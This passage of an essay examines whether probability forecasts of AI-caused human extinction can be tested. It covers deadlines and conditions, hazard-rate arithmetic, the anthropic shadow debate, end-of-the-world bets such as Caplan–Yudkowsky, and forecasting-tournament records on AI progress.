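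If the groups had given the same two figures for eleven independent events, and none of the events had happened, the combined ratio would favour the sceptics by more than 20 to 1. Statistical methods for comparing forecasters depend on series like this. *Evaluating Probability Forecasts* (Lai, Gross and Shen, 2011) compares forecasters by their average scores over many events, because nobody knows the true probability of any one event. One of its methods for estimating the margin of error sorts the events into sets with equal true probabilities, and each set must contain at least two events. For a single event, the obvious estimate of the true probability is the outcome itself, 0% or 100%, which is useless for judging a forecast of 25%.

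Vasco Grilo and Greg Colbourn have bet on a disagreement of this kind. In 2024, Grilo gave €10,000 to PauseAI, a group Colbourn supports that campaigns for a halt to AI development. In return, Colbourn will pay €20,000, adjusted for inflation, if he or any of his heirs are alive at the end of 2027. According to Grilo's *I bet Greg Colbourn 10 kEUR that AI will not kill us*, Colbourn thought there was about a 50% chance that doom would prevent the payment, while Grilo put the risk of extinction at one in ten million a year. If humanity survives, Colbourn will lose the money, but the outcome will favour Grilo's forecast by only about 2 to 1, whereas extinction would favour Colbourn's by more than a million to one.

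A real bet is also a less reliable guide to what people believe than an imaginary one. Colbourn wrote that he bet mainly to show how seriously he took the danger, and that the good PauseAI could do with the money in 2024 would outweigh his loss from repaying it later.

### Deadlines

All these results assume that the forecaster named a deadline. Without one, a tester can't reject even a 99.99% probability of catastrophe, however long humanity lasts.

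Leaving out the deadline can protect a claim of high probability from refutation, such as the claim that AI will almost certainly kill everyone, but it doesn't protect a claim of low probability. TechRadar's *Top AI researcher says AI will end humanity* reports that LeCun put the chance of AI wiping out humanity at less than 0.01%. That claim has no deadline either, but if the catastrophe happened in any year, a bet against the claim at the odds it implies would pay at least 10,000 times the stake.

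Even when forecasters give a date, it may change as others repeat the claim. Shendruk (2026), in *Stop trusting the extinction math*, quotes Hubinger's figure of over 10% "within the next decade" and, a few sentences later, describes it as the chance that AI will destroy us by 2030. If the risk is the same every year, the earlier deadline more than doubles the yearly risk. TechRadar gives Hinton's 10% a deadline of 20 years, while Fortune (2026) gives his 10–20% a deadline of 30 years. Neither change affects whether a test would reject figures this low, but a similar change to a 95% claim could make a tester reject it years too early.

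People who bet on the end of the world have had to set their terms more carefully. Caplan, an economist, paid Yudkowsky $100 and will receive $200, adjusted for inflation, if AI has not ended the world by 1 January 2030 (Caplan, 2017). Caplan paid first because Yudkowsky could not collect his winnings if the world had ended. The world will not count as ended if there are still biological humans on the surface of the Earth (Caplan, 2026, *Another End-of-the-World Bet*). Colbourn has since accepted the same terms, with $250 paid up front and $500 to be repaid.

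That definition leaves little room for argument, but Caplan's victory wouldn't refute Yudkowsky's figure of about 95–100%, because that figure has no deadline, unlike the bet. Accepting the bet also doesn't commit a person to 95%. Leaving aside interest and other motives, its terms would appeal to anyone who put the chance of survival until 2030 below 50%.

### Conditions

Many forecasts are conditional on someone building superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people. Torres, a philosopher, reports Yudkowsky's figure as above 95% and quotes a 2023 article in which Yudkowsky described the most likely result of "building a superhumanly smart AI". Survival can't count against such a forecast until someone has built one. If no one ever does, the tester gets the stake back, for a score of exactly 1.

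A high conditional probability can also produce a moderate overall probability. Suppose a forecaster gives a 95% chance of catastrophe if anyone builds superintelligence before 2040, a 50% chance that someone will, and no chance of catastrophe otherwise. The overall probability is then 47.5%, which a tester cannot reject whether or not the catastrophe happens. To test the 95%, people would need to know whether anyone had built superintelligence before 2040, and the forecaster would have to agree.

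The prediction-market question *If most of the economy becomes automated without us all dying* is an attempt to supply the missing test for Yudkowsky. Its trigger is AI systems receiving a larger share of the world's income than human workers do. Traders gave a 46% chance that Yudkowsky will admit he was wrong if some people are still alive within 24 months of that point. He could reasonably answer that AI might earn most of the world's income without being smarter than humans in the relevant way. By Vovk's standard, the trigger tests Yudkowsky's claim only if Yudkowsky accepted the trigger beforehand.

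In November 2026, Nikola Jurkovic of METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems for dangerous abilities, compared the chance that humanity will be "destroyed or disempowered before the end of 2030" to a coin toss. Faisal (2026), in *AI Researcher Warns Humanity Faces a 'Coin Toss' on Survival by 2030*, also quotes the forecast's condition that there is no "substantial deliberate slowdown" of frontier AI development. The headline of Deccan Chronicle's *AI Poses 50% Risk to Humanity by 2030, Researcher Warns* (2026) omits this condition. If governments or companies do slow development in this way, survival will not test the forecast. If they don't, survival will count against it by a factor of 2, which is too little to reject it.

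### How long survival would have to last

Some people think of the danger as a risk that humanity runs every year. If the hazard rate h is constant, the probability of surviving for t years is (1 − h) multiplied by itself t times, or (1 − h)ᵗ. A tester can reject h once this falls to α, which happens after

t = ln α / ln(1 − h)

years, where ln is the natural logarithm.

| Yearly hazard rate | Years of survival needed at the 0.05 level | Years needed at the 0.01 level |
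|---|---|---|
| 50% | 4.3 | 6.6 |
| 10% | 28 | 44 |
| 1% | 298 | 458 |

A betting test gives the same answer. If the claimed hazard rate is 10% a year, a tester who bets everything on survival each year multiplies their capital by 1.11 with each win, and needs about 28 years to reach 20 times the starting amount.

Few forecasters state a hazard rate, but a tester can calculate one from a probability with a deadline by assuming the risk is the same every year. A 10% chance of extinction within a decade works out to about 1.05% a year. If a forecaster maintained that rate indefinitely, about 284 years of survival would refute it.

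This assumption can badly distort a forecast that has its own timetable. Critch's 85% includes a 35% chance that humanity dies out because it loses control of an early, highly capable AI system. Of that 35%, 28 percentage points come from events before 2030 that would leave everyone dead by 2040. The other 50% is the chance that people gradually hand the economy over to machines that don't need them, with the last humans most likely dying in the 2040s. On this timetable, survival to 2040 has a probability of roughly 72% and would give a score of about 1.4 against Critch. A tester who spread the 85% evenly over the years would put the score at about 3. Most of the evidence against Critch could come only in the final decade.

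### Near-certain predictions with a date

Survival can justify rejecting only a forecast that gave catastrophe a probability close to 1, set a deadline and described the event clearly. Such forecasts of AI catastrophe are hard to find.

Roman Yampolskiy's estimate comes closest to a claim that a single outcome could reject. In a 2024 interview, Lex Fridman asked him for the probability that superintelligent AI would destroy all human civilisation and, when Yampolskiy asked for a time frame, proposed a hundred years. According to Lex Fridman Podcast's *Transcript for Roman Yampolskiy*, Yampolskiy then compared controlling such AI to building a "perpetual safety machine", which he considered as impossible as perpetual motion. Fridman gave the number in his introduction as 99.99% "and many more nines", while Business Insider reported it as 99.9% within the next hundred years.

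If civilisation still exists in 2124, a tester could reject either figure, with a score of 1,000 against 99.9% or 10,000 against 99.99%. A tester who assumed a constant hazard rate could reject them much sooner, in about 2067 for 99.9% and 2057 for 99.99%. But Yampolskiy has not said the risk is the same every year, and he expects developers to keep control of their systems for a while before losing it.

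jessicata's collection includes a prediction with a much earlier deadline. In 2025, Daniel Faggella was "nearly completely certain" that within five years the world would be "rattled to its foundation", with humanity's decline close at hand. If that means a probability of at least 95%, a tester would reject the claim if the world were calm at the end of 2030. However, Faggella didn't say what would count as rattling the world, so testers could disagree about whether to reject it.

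Yampolskiy's forecast describes a clearer event, but he also stated his view conditionally in the same interview, saying, "If we create general superintelligences, I don't see a good outcome". He added that the only way to win was not to play. If nobody has built superintelligence by 2124, people's survival will be no evidence against that conditional claim.

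## When the outcome that would refute the claim leaves no witness

Unlike an election forecast, a forecast of human extinction can be graded only if the event doesn't happen. At the 0.05 level, only extinction could justify rejecting the superforecasters' 0.38% chance of extinction from AI by 2100, and then nobody would be left to reject it. However, anyone alive in 2124 can reject Yampolskiy's 99.9%.

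People can therefore reject high probabilities for a terminal event but never low ones, because nobody would survive to do so. Even if the record comes to include many failed predictions of doom, it will never include a failed assurance of safety. For example, if AI killed everyone, nobody could tell LeCun that his estimate of less than 0.01% had been too low.

### Are low claims unfalsifiable?

In Popper's logical sense, a claim is falsifiable if some possible basic statement contradicts it, whether or not anyone ever makes that statement. Extinction can't contradict the 0.38% estimate, since no outcome contradicts a probability. But a forecaster who accepts a rejection rule has in effect added a plainer claim, that people will be alive in 2101. That claim would be contradicted by a set of basic statements such as "Molten rock covered this spot at noon on 1 January 2101", one for every habitable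 place. "Nobody is alive" is not a basic statement, because it doesn't assert that any particular thing exists.

The best argument for the logical sense is that the content of a claim shouldn't depend on who can check it. A black swan that died before people reached Australia was as much a counterexample to "All swans are white" as one in a zoo today. Astronomers on Mars could see that humanity had died out and reject the 0.38% forecast, but the forecast means the same thing whether or not they exist.

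In the practical sense, a claim is testable only if someone could accept a statement that contradicts it. Popper's comparison with a jury also supports this reading, because after an extinction nobody would be left to serve as the jury or to learn from the mistake.

If AI caused human extinction, AI systems might remain that could record it and apply the rejection rule. That might satisfy someone who asks only for a witness, but the rejection would come too late to help a government that had relied on the 0.38% estimate.

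Low probability claims about extinction are therefore falsifiable in the logical sense, once the forecaster has accepted a rule for rejecting them, but nobody can test them by waiting for the outcome. This practical limit matters more to anyone who has to act on the figure, because every record they ever see will show that extinction has not happened, which is consistent with the figure even if it is a hundred times too low.

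### A thousand worlds

Suppose 1,000 worlds each face 100 independent hazards in turn. If each hazard has a 1% chance of ending the world that faces it, a world has a 36.6% chance of surviving all 100 (0.99^100), so about 366 worlds survive. If the chance is 5%, about 6 survive. In both cases, the survivors look back on 100 hazards and no catastrophes.

Suppose the survivors test two claims, that the rate is 1% per hazard and that it is 5%. An empty record has a probability of 36.6% under the first claim and 0.6% under the second, so at the 0.05 level they reject only the second.

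| | True rate 1% | True rate 5% |
|---|---|---|
| Worlds with survivors | 366 | 6 |
| Catastrophes on record in each | 0 | 0 |
| Verdict on "the rate is 1%" | Keep, correctly | Keep, wrongly |
| Verdict on "the rate is 5%" | Reject, correctly | Reject, wrongly |

If the hazards were survivable, a tester in each world could reject the claim that the rate is 1% after four or more catastrophes. With a true rate of 1%, testers would wrongly reject the claim in about 18 of the 1,000 worlds. With a true rate of 5%, they would correctly reject it in about 742. When the hazards are terminal, that number falls to zero, because no tester survives to count even one catastrophe.

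This creates a problem for anyone who, like Neyman, justifies a rejection rule by its long-run error rate. If the true rate is 5%, the rule for rejecting 5% gives a wrong verdict in only 6 worlds out of 1,000. But those six are the only worlds where anybody applies the rule, so every recorded verdict is wrong. In ordinary testing, the researchers who correctly kept a true claim are still around, and their results outnumber the mistakes. Here those researchers are dead, so nobody can check the rule's error rate against the recorded verdicts.

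Scoring forecasters doesn't help either. In every surviving world, a forecaster who gave each hazard a 0% chance has a perfect Brier score, and one who correctly said 5% has a slightly worse score. Survivors who promote the forecasters with the best scores will therefore always promote those who gave the lowest probabilities.

### The anthropic shadow

Ćirković (2007) argued in *Evolutionary Catastrophes and the Goldilocks Problem* that a record without catastrophes misleads survivors about how often they occur. His example was an eruption on the scale of Toba, a volcano in Sumatra that erupted about 74,000 years ago and, according to one speculative hypothesis, left only about 1,000 people alive. Suppose there is a 50% chance of such an eruption in a given period, and a 10% chance that humanity survives it if it happens. Out of 1,000 worlds, 500 have no eruption, and people survive in 50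 of the other 500. Only 50 of the 550 worlds with people, or 1 in 11, have an eruption in their past.

Someone who took 1/11 as the risk would underestimate the true risk of 1/2 by a factor of 5.5. That factor grows without limit as eruptions become deadlier, because fewer of the worlds where one occurs have survivors to record it.

Ćirković, Sandberg and Bostrom named the problem in *Anthropic Shadow* (2010). The shadow is the set of histories that nobody could observe because they would have left no observers. For events certain to cause extinction, they concluded that "we should have no confidence in historically based probability estimates". In *Nature* in 2005, Max Tegmark and Nick Bostrom had argued that if intelligent observers need nearly four billion years to evolve, life's survival on Earth for that long doesn't by itself let us reject, with 99% confidence, the hypothesis that a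 typical region of space is sterilised every thousand years.

Philosophers know the underlying dispute from a story in John Leslie's *Universes* (1989). Fifty marksmen fire at a prisoner, who finds that they have all missed. Leslie thought the prisoner should suspect that they had meant to miss. Elliott Sober disagreed, because the prisoner could not have observed anything except survival. Sober did allow a bystander to draw Leslie's conclusion, because a bystander could have seen the prisoner die.

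Applied to hazards, the argument has three premises:

1. The evidence that survivors have is a record with no terminal catastrophe in it.
2. Every survivor has such a record, whatever the hazard rate is.
3. An observation that was certain under two hypotheses doesn't favour either of them.

If all three are true, the survivors of the 1,000 worlds can't tell from their records whether the rate was 1% or 5%, so they aren't justified in rejecting 5%.

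### Why survival is still evidence

The other side disputes the first premise. Survivors know that the record is empty, but they also know that their world survived, which was much more likely if the risk was 1% than if it was 5%. Jonathan Weisberg made this kind of reply to Sober in 2005. He argued that Sober had confused what the prisoner knows with what the prisoner should assume when asking how likely the evidence was. The prisoner knows that he is alive, but if he assumes it when asking that question, he discards his most important evidence.

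Astrobiologists have the same argument about the origin of life. In 1983 the physicist Brandon Carter argued that we could only have found ourselves on a planet where life began, so we can't infer anything about how probable that was from the fact that it began here. *Implications of the Pessimistic Lower Limit on the Drake Equation* (2026) says this treats our existence as if it had always been a given, and gives the counterexample of a coin that has landed heads many times in a row. Those tosses are evidence about the coin even though we know how they came out.

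*The Abiogenesis Timescale* (2025) repeats one of the philosopher Cory Juhl's blunter examples, that our existence is evidence against the hypothesis that a pandemic wiped out humanity 1,000 years ago. Our existence in fact refutes that hypothesis. Someone who thinks survival is uninformative can accept this, because a hypothesis that leaves no observers can't be true if there are any. But they then have to say that survival refutes a claimed 100% chance of extinction and is no evidence at all against a claimed 99.9999% chance, which is hard to believe.

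*Dispelling the Anthropic Shadow* (Thomas 2024) gives the most thorough reply. Thomas imagines Jack, who lives on Earth, and Jill, who lives on Mars, where there is no risk of extinction. Both want to know how often supervolcanoes erupt on Earth. Unlike Jack, Jill could have found that the Earth was dead, so even Sober's argument lets her treat its survival as evidence. But if they share what they know, they have the same facts about the Earth's history and about who lives where. The only difference is that one can say "I am Jack" and the other "I am Jill", and Thomas sees no reason why that should bear on how often supervolcanoes erupt.

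If a watcher like Jill stood beside each of the 1,000 worlds, 366 of the watchers would see their neighbours survive if the true rate were 1%, and only 6 would if it were 5%. A watcher who sees survival therefore has evidence that favours 1% over 5% by about 62 to 1. If Thomas is right, the survivors have equally strong evidence for 1% over 5%.

Thomas also explains the error in the factor of 5.5. Suppose 11 periods have passed with exactly one eruption, which humanity survived, and compare an eruption rate of 1/2 per period with a rate of 1/11. Each eruption still has a 90% chance of killing everyone.

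| | Rate of 1/2 | Rate of 1/11 |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of surviving all 11 periods | 0.14% | 39% |
| Chance of exactly one eruption, given survival | 39% | 9.9% |
| Chance of surviving with exactly one eruption | 0.054% | 3.9% |

The shadow appears in the second row. If survivors take their survival for granted, a single eruption favours the higher rate by about 4 to 1, because worlds with more eruptions than that have mostly died out. But the first row favours the lower rate by about 280 to 1. Together, the two rows favour the lower rate, 1/11, which is the frequency in the record, by about 72 to 1. Thomas compares ignoring the first row to a doctor's mistake of reading a test result without considering how common the disease is.

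The deaths are irrelevant to the calculation. Thomas replaces them with a dog that sometimes barks when a coin lands heads. If the dog stays silent, there were probably fewer heads than there might have been, but someone who has already counted the heads learns nothing more about the coin from the silence. *Against Anthropic Shadow* makes a similar argument using the colour of a planet's sky.

The argument is more open to dispute if all 1,000 worlds exist and share a single unknown rate, because there will almost certainly be survivors somewhere, whichever rate is true. People who take their own existence for granted, and ask only what survivors would see, will again learn nothing from having survived. People who think they were more likely to exist if there were more survivors will again arrive at the ratio of 62 to 1. Philosophers have argued for years over which approach is right. Thomas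 tries to avoid the choice by holding that people who know which world is theirs should match their expectations about it to the known chances. At a rate of 5%, your own world had a 0.6% chance of surviving, however many others there are. Thomas expects this step to be controversial.

*On the foundations of anthropic reasoning* (2026) supports the same conclusion in passing. In its example, Alice has survived a calamity, and her survival is some evidence that a large proportion of humanity also survived.

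### What survivors may reject

If survival is uninformative, no one could ever use the outcome to reject a stated probability of extinction. A low probability could be refuted only by an extinction that left nobody to observe it, and people still being alive could not refute a high one.

People who accept the shadow can still use other evidence. Tegmark and Bostrom considered vacuum decay, a hypothetical change in empty space that would destroy every planet it reached and stop new ones from forming. If such events were frequent, most observers would live on planets that formed early. The Earth formed rather late, about 9 billion years after the big bang. From this they ruled out an average interval of less than 2.5 billion years with 95% confidence. Thomas calculates that survival alone would have ruled out anything under 4.5 billion years, so avoiding the shadow changed the limit by less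 than a factor of two.

Andrew Snyder-Beattie, Toby Ord and Michael Bonsall estimated in 2019 how likely natural events are to wipe out humanity in a given year. Our species has survived for about 200,000 years, which is a million times more likely if the yearly risk is one in 100 million than if it is 7 in 100,000. But they worried that a species might need 200,000 years to become capable of studying its own history. Anyone who estimated the risk would then find a past at least that long, and in the extreme case the factor of a million would shrink to one. Thomas answers that humanity had to avoid extinction to become capable of studying anything, so the fact that it did is evidence of a low risk. Including that evidence in the calculation restores the factor of a million.

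On Thomas's view, survivors of 100 hazards may reject a 5% rate. If the rate really is 5%, six worlds in 1,000 will reject it wrongly, and nothing in their records could warn them. *On the foundations of anthropic reasoning* treats such errors as a normal risk of reasoning from evidence. Someone who knew nothing about the populations of countries except that they were born in Monaco could reasonably give a 75% probability to Monaco having more people than the United States. They would be wrong, but very few people are born in Monaco. Similarly, a tester can rely on misleading records being improbable beforehand, but not on the people who have such records being able to tell.

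How far survivors should change their minds depends on how sure they were to begin with. Dynomight (2024), in *Datasets that change the odds you exist*, argues that disputes over observers are really disputes about that initial certainty. In one version of a party game, a guest who survives pulling the trigger of a revolver knows that the gun is empty. In another, every revolver has bullets in half its chambers, so a guest who survives the first shot learns nothing about the second.

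Dynomight's real example is nuclear war. The estimated risk in 1962 was 1% a year, and the next 62 years passed without one. Someone who thought in 1962 that the annual risk might be anything from 0% to about 5%, with an average of 1%, should now put it at about 0.64%. Someone who was almost certain that it was 1% should have lowered their estimate only to 0.986%.

The same goes for the 1,000 worlds. If half have a rate of 1% and half have 5%, about 183 of the first group and 3 of the second will survive, and each survivor can be 98% confident of living in a 1% world. But if only one world in 1,000 has the lower rate, a survivor should still be 94% confident that the rate is 5%. The rejection rule leads to the same conclusion in both cases because it doesn't depend on how plausible the claim was beforehand.

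The shadow is even less of a problem for forecasts that people make before the danger arrives. Thomas gives the example of a man who finds ten centenarians on a Mediterranean diet, none of whom has had a fatal heart attack. He learns nothing about the diet from this, because he chose people who had already reached 100. If he had picked ten young people on the diet at random and they had all reached 100, that would have been impressive. A forecaster and a tester who agree on a rule in 2026 are like the man who picks young people. They are already alive, they know that Yampolskiy's 99.9% gives civilisation one chance in a thousand of reaching 2124, and they can agree now to count its survival against him. This test is fair even if the shadow distorts what people infer from the distant past.

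But survival is evidence only about hazards that people have been exposed to. Two hundred thousand years without extinction is good evidence that asteroids and volcanoes rarely kill everyone, but it is no evidence about superintelligent AI, which did not exist during that time.

### Bets that nobody can collect

People who distrust stated probabilities often propose betting on them. The Italian mathematician Bruno de Finetti, who defined a person's probabilities by the odds at which they would bet, required an event to be clear enough for the parties to settle the bet without dispute. Extinction can meet that requirement, but if it happens, nobody will be left to pay or collect.

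Market prices for such bets are therefore a poor guide to the risk. Suppose a contract pays $1 in 2031 if humanity has died out by then. It is worthless to everyone, including a trader who is certain of doom. The opposite contract pays $1 if humanity is still alive. Like a bank deposit that will grow to $1 by 2031, it gives its owner a dollar if humanity survives and nothing useful if it doesn't. Optimists and pessimists should therefore be willing to pay about the same for the contract as for the deposit. A price of 85 cents could reflect interest alone, so it would be a mistake to read it as a 15% chance of extinction.

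Nobody has to pay out on Shafer's imaginary bets, because the tester only keeps score, but someone must still be alive after the catastrophe to calculate that score.

In 2012, the economist Garett Jones suggested a way around the problem of payment. *Betting on bad futures* explains it with an example in which Alice thinks the world will end in a year and Bob doesn't. Bob pays Alice now, and she enjoys the money for a year. If the world is still there, she pays him back more than he gave her.

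*My End-of-the-World Bet with Eliezer Yudkowsky* (Caplan, 2017) gives the full terms of a $100 bet of this kind, most of which deal with awkward cases. If either man dies, the bet passes to his heirs, although Yudkowsky's heir owes nothing unless he leaves them more than $200. If everything looks normal on the Earth's surface, Yudkowsky can't refuse to pay on the grounds that an AI may be deceiving everyone. If someone deliberately uses an AI under their own control to end the world, Caplan wins, though he probably couldn't collect.

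### What a bet paid in advance reveals

A bet paid in advance is a loan that the borrower has to repay only if the world survives. In practice, that is true of every loan, because no lender can collect after an extinction. A pessimist who could borrow from a bank at a lower rate than Caplan's would therefore do better to take the bank loan, however likely extinction is.

Doubling $100 over 13 years takes a return of about 5.5% a year above inflation, and Caplan himself described the bet as mainly a wager that real interest rates would stay below that. Suppose Yudkowsky valued $100 in 2017 as much as $129 in 2030, which corresponds to 2% a year. The bet would then appeal to him if he thought the chance of doom was above about 35%. At 5.5% a year, someone who thought doom was impossible would still break even. Anyone inferring a probability from the bet therefore has to know what else the two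 of them could have done with the money.

Caplan's 2026 bet with Colbourn is more revealing, because Colbourn has to repay double in less than four years, which is more than 19% a year above inflation. Few people would borrow on those terms unless they expected not to repay or had some other reason. Colbourn, who campaigns against AI development, has other reasons to bet.

Caplan added that he had never met a pessimist who claimed to be borrowing massively to enjoy their final years, and that they obviously would if they took their view seriously. The economic model in *The Paradox of Doom* (2025) gives him some support, since in it a risk of extinction makes people more impatient to consume before the extinction happens. But not borrowing is weak evidence of insincerity. Someone who puts the risk at 25% still expects to repay the money, banks limit what they will lend, and many pessimists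 would rather spend their last good years trying to prevent the catastrophe than enjoying themselves. *The Paradox of Doom* also points out that extinction can seem distant and speculative in a way that one's own death does not, so people may believe in the risk without acting on it.

The bet is a crude test of the probability. If people are alive in 2030, Yudkowsky will pay, but that result won't distinguish Caplan, who scoffs at the idea, from someone who thought there was a 30% chance of doom and would also have taken Caplan's side at 2% interest. If the world ends, Yudkowsky will have had the use of $100, but nobody will be alive to credit him with the forecast.

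Yudkowsky wanted the bet partly because Caplan had a perfect public betting record. He asked Caplan to announce that he, Yudkowsky, would strongly prefer the world not to be destroyed and was trying to exploit Caplan's "amazing bet-winning abilities" to that end. Under the terms they agreed, Caplan can lose only if no one is left on Earth, so no one on Earth could ever see the loss on his record.

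## Testing the forecaster instead of the forecast

Caplan's record of won bets is evidence of how well he forecasts, whatever happens to his bet with Yudkowsky. People who can't test a probability of catastrophe can use the same kind of evidence about whoever produced it. A forecaster asked about extinction may already have answered hundreds of questions about elections, prices and wars whose outcomes are now known. The argument is that if the forecaster has been reliable on those questions, their probability for the catastrophe deserves weight too.

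### What a good record looks like

The usual standard is calibration, which means that events a forecaster rates at 20% happen about 20% of the time, and likewise for other probabilities. Vovk, Takemura and Shafer (2018) point out in *Defensive Forecasting* that calibration is necessary for good forecasting but far from sufficient, because a perfectly calibrated forecaster can still ignore useful information. If it rains on two days out of ten, a forecaster who says 20% every day is calibrated, even if the available data show which days are likely to be wet. The Brier score, averaged over many questions, also rewards forecasters for using such information.

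| Forecaster | Forecasts of rain | Calibrated? | Average Brier score (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ann | 20% every day | Yes | 0.16 |
| Ben | 50% on four days, including both rainy ones, and 0% on the rest | Yes | 0.10 |
| Cara | 5% every day | No | 0.18 |

Ann knows only how often it rains. Ben can also tell which days are likely to be dry, and scores better for it.

A low score over hundreds of frequent, short-term questions shows real skill, but applying this result to extinction forecasts assumes that the skill carries over to a single unprecedented event that may be decades away. This assumption is the weak point of the argument, because forecasters can answer short-term questions with recent data and many similar cases, and they soon find out when they were wrong. *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk* (Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock, 2022) calls forecasting tournaments "misaligned"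 with the goal of useful forecasts of existential risk, because feedback is slow and good proxies for the long-run outcome are hard to find.

### Small probabilities need hundreds of questions

Even without that problem, a forecaster's record is a poor test of small probabilities unless it contains a great many of them. If a forecaster gives 1% to each of a series of independent events and none of them occurs, a tester needs about 300 such events to reject the 1% as too high at the 0.05 level. The tester would need nearly 800 if the forecasts were 0.38%, the superforecasters' figure for extinction from AI, and about 3,000 if they were 0.1%.

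The more dangerous mistake is to say 0.1% when the truth is 1%. A tester could usually detect it with 300 such questions by rejecting the 0.1% claim if two or more of the events occur. This rule has a less than 4% chance of rejecting the claim if it is correct, and about an 80% chance if the true rate is 1%.

However, this mistake barely changes the Brier score. If three of the 300 events happen, a forecaster who said 1% every time will score 0.00990 and one who said 0.1% will score 0.00998. Saying 60% when the truth is 50% worsens the score, on average, by over a hundred times that difference. Tournaments that rank people by Brier score therefore reward skill in the middle of the scale far more than the ability to tell 1% from 0.1%, which matters a great deal when the event is extinction. Comparing the probabilities that the two forecasters gave to the whole record works better, and favours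 the one who said 1% by about 68 to 1.

### The tournament and its follow-up

The largest attempt to find out whether short-run skill carries over is the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which the Forecasting Research Institute ran from June to October 2022. It included 80 superforecasters and 89 experts, many of them specialists in AI, nuclear war, pandemics or climate change. Its 172 questions covered periods from the next few years to the end of the century. The organisers rewarded participants for accuracy and for arguments that made other people's forecasts more accurate.

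*Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* (Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) offers an explanation for why months of discussion changed so few minds about the long-run risks. The participants most worried about AI gave particularly extreme forecasts for the long run but not for the short run. They also overestimated how high other people's long-run forecasts would be. Karger and colleagues suggest that people look for evidence that confirms their views when there is less risk that the outcome will embarrass them. If so, a good short-run record would be a poor guide to the long-run forecasts of both worried participants and sceptics, because the risk of embarrassment mainly restrains short-run forecasts.

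By mid-2025, 38 of the questions had resolved, and the Forecasting Research Institute graded the forecasts in *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament*. Superforecasters and experts answering questions in their own field were almost equally accurate. The Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* reports a gap of 0.18 standard deviations between the most and least accurate groups of participants, which was not statistically significant. Both superforecasters and experts were much more accurate than a sample of educated members of the public.

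The Institute then checked whether accuracy on these questions correlated with participants' estimates of the risks by 2100. The correlations were all close to zero, and none was statistically significant. Looking to the participants with the best records therefore doesn't help in choosing between a low estimate of extinction risk and a high one.

Short-run skill may still be relevant, because with only 38 questions, luck has a large effect on each person's score and could hide a modest connection. But anyone who wants to rely on that connection has to show that it exists, and the best available data don't show it.

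Another result suggests caution about forecasting records in general. Individual forecasters failed to beat an algorithm that always predicted no change, partly because many questions concerned unlikely events that didn't happen or quantities that move slowly. So an algorithm that uses no knowledge of the world can earn a better record than a typical superforecaster. It would predict that humanity will survive to 2100, as it would have predicted survival in every year of human history.

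### What forecasters expected of AI

The participants did worst on AI. Four questions asked about scores on benchmarks, which are standard sets of problems for AI systems, or about a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad. The table gives the probability each group assigned to what happened.

| Outcome | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score achieved on MATH (competition mathematics) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
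| Score achieved on MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score achieved on QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-level performance at the Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |

A tester who had chosen the Olympiad question in advance could reject the superforecasters' 2.3% at the 0.05 level, but not the experts' 8.6%. The four results together would favour the experts by about 65 to 1 if the questions were independent, but they are not, since one mistaken belief about how fast language models would improve could explain all four misses.

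The results also do not show that the experts understood technology better. Both groups expected too much progress in climate technology, and the experts were further off. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 a kilogram in 2024, while the superforecasters' median forecast had been $4.50 and the experts' $3.50. A general tendency to expect rapid change would explain why the experts did better on AI and worse on climate technology.

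The researcher Jacob Steinhardt had found the same weakness in an earlier experiment. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) recounts how he collected forecasts of AI benchmark results between 2021 and 2023. Superforecasters underestimated progress the most, and they still underestimated it in the second year, when machine-learning researchers' forecasts had improved.

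Forecasts made for the end of 2025 were better, at least on benchmarks. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* covers a survey of 421 people, most of them fairly new to the field and worried about AI.

| Question | Value when the survey began | Median forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath (very hard mathematics) | 2% | 40% | 40.7% |
| SWE-bench Verified (fixing software faults) | 55% | 88% | 80.9% |
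| OSWorld (simple computer tasks) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| Cybench (cybersecurity contests) | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| Annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
| Americans who name technology as the country's most important problem | About 0.4% | 2% | About 0.6% |

The survey also asked whether OpenAI would raise its own ratings of the danger from its models. The median forecasts were 60% for cybersecurity, 65% for models acting autonomously and 30% for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. OpenAI raised all three ratings. Their average Brier score is 0.26, slightly worse than the 0.25 from answering 50% each time, though three questions are too few to judge the forecasters.

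Three quarters of these respondents gave more than a 10% chance that machines able to do every job better and more cheaply than people would lead to "extremely bad" outcomes such as extinction. Their success with FrontierMath should not count in favour of that view. Respondents who expected such machines by 2030 did about as well on the survey as those who expected them later, so the results couldn't settle even the dispute about timing.

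In spring 2026, AI nearly reached a level that forecasters were predicting for the end of the year. Between 20 April and 11 May, the Forecasting Research Institute asked its standing panel how long a software task AI would be able to complete with 80% success by the end of the year, measured by the time a human expert needs. The best result when the survey opened was 1.5 hours. *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports a median forecast of 3.4 hours from the experts and 3.5 from the superforecasters. On 8 May, before the survey closed, METR published a result of 3 hours and 6 minutes for a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model, so at least four fifths of the rise that each group expected by December had happened within three weeks.

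### What counts as a correct forecast

A record also depends on the wording of the questions. In *AI 2027*, a detailed scenario published in 2025, the AI Futures Project predicted that OpenAI's annualised revenue would reach $18 billion by the end of that year, and it reached about $20 billion. The scenario's forecast of coding ability is harder to grade. The project's *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* reports that progress was 1.04 times as fast as a central version of its model had implied, but only 0.66 times as fast as the curve in a graph it had originally shared. A tester who insists on forecasts fixed in advance would have to grade the graph, even though it contained an error.

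The Forecasting Research Institute asked its panel whether AI would solve, or substantially help to solve, a Millennium Prize problem. *Wave 2* (2025) gives median forecasts of 10% by 2027 and 20% by 2030. Dan Mayland, a professional superforecaster, gave 2% and 40%. In the Institute's *A Professional Superforecaster Walks Us Through His AI Progress Forecasts*, Mayland explains that his first figure is low because the question requires recognition by the Clay Mathematics Institute, which awards the prizes and recognises a solution only when at least two years have passed since publication.

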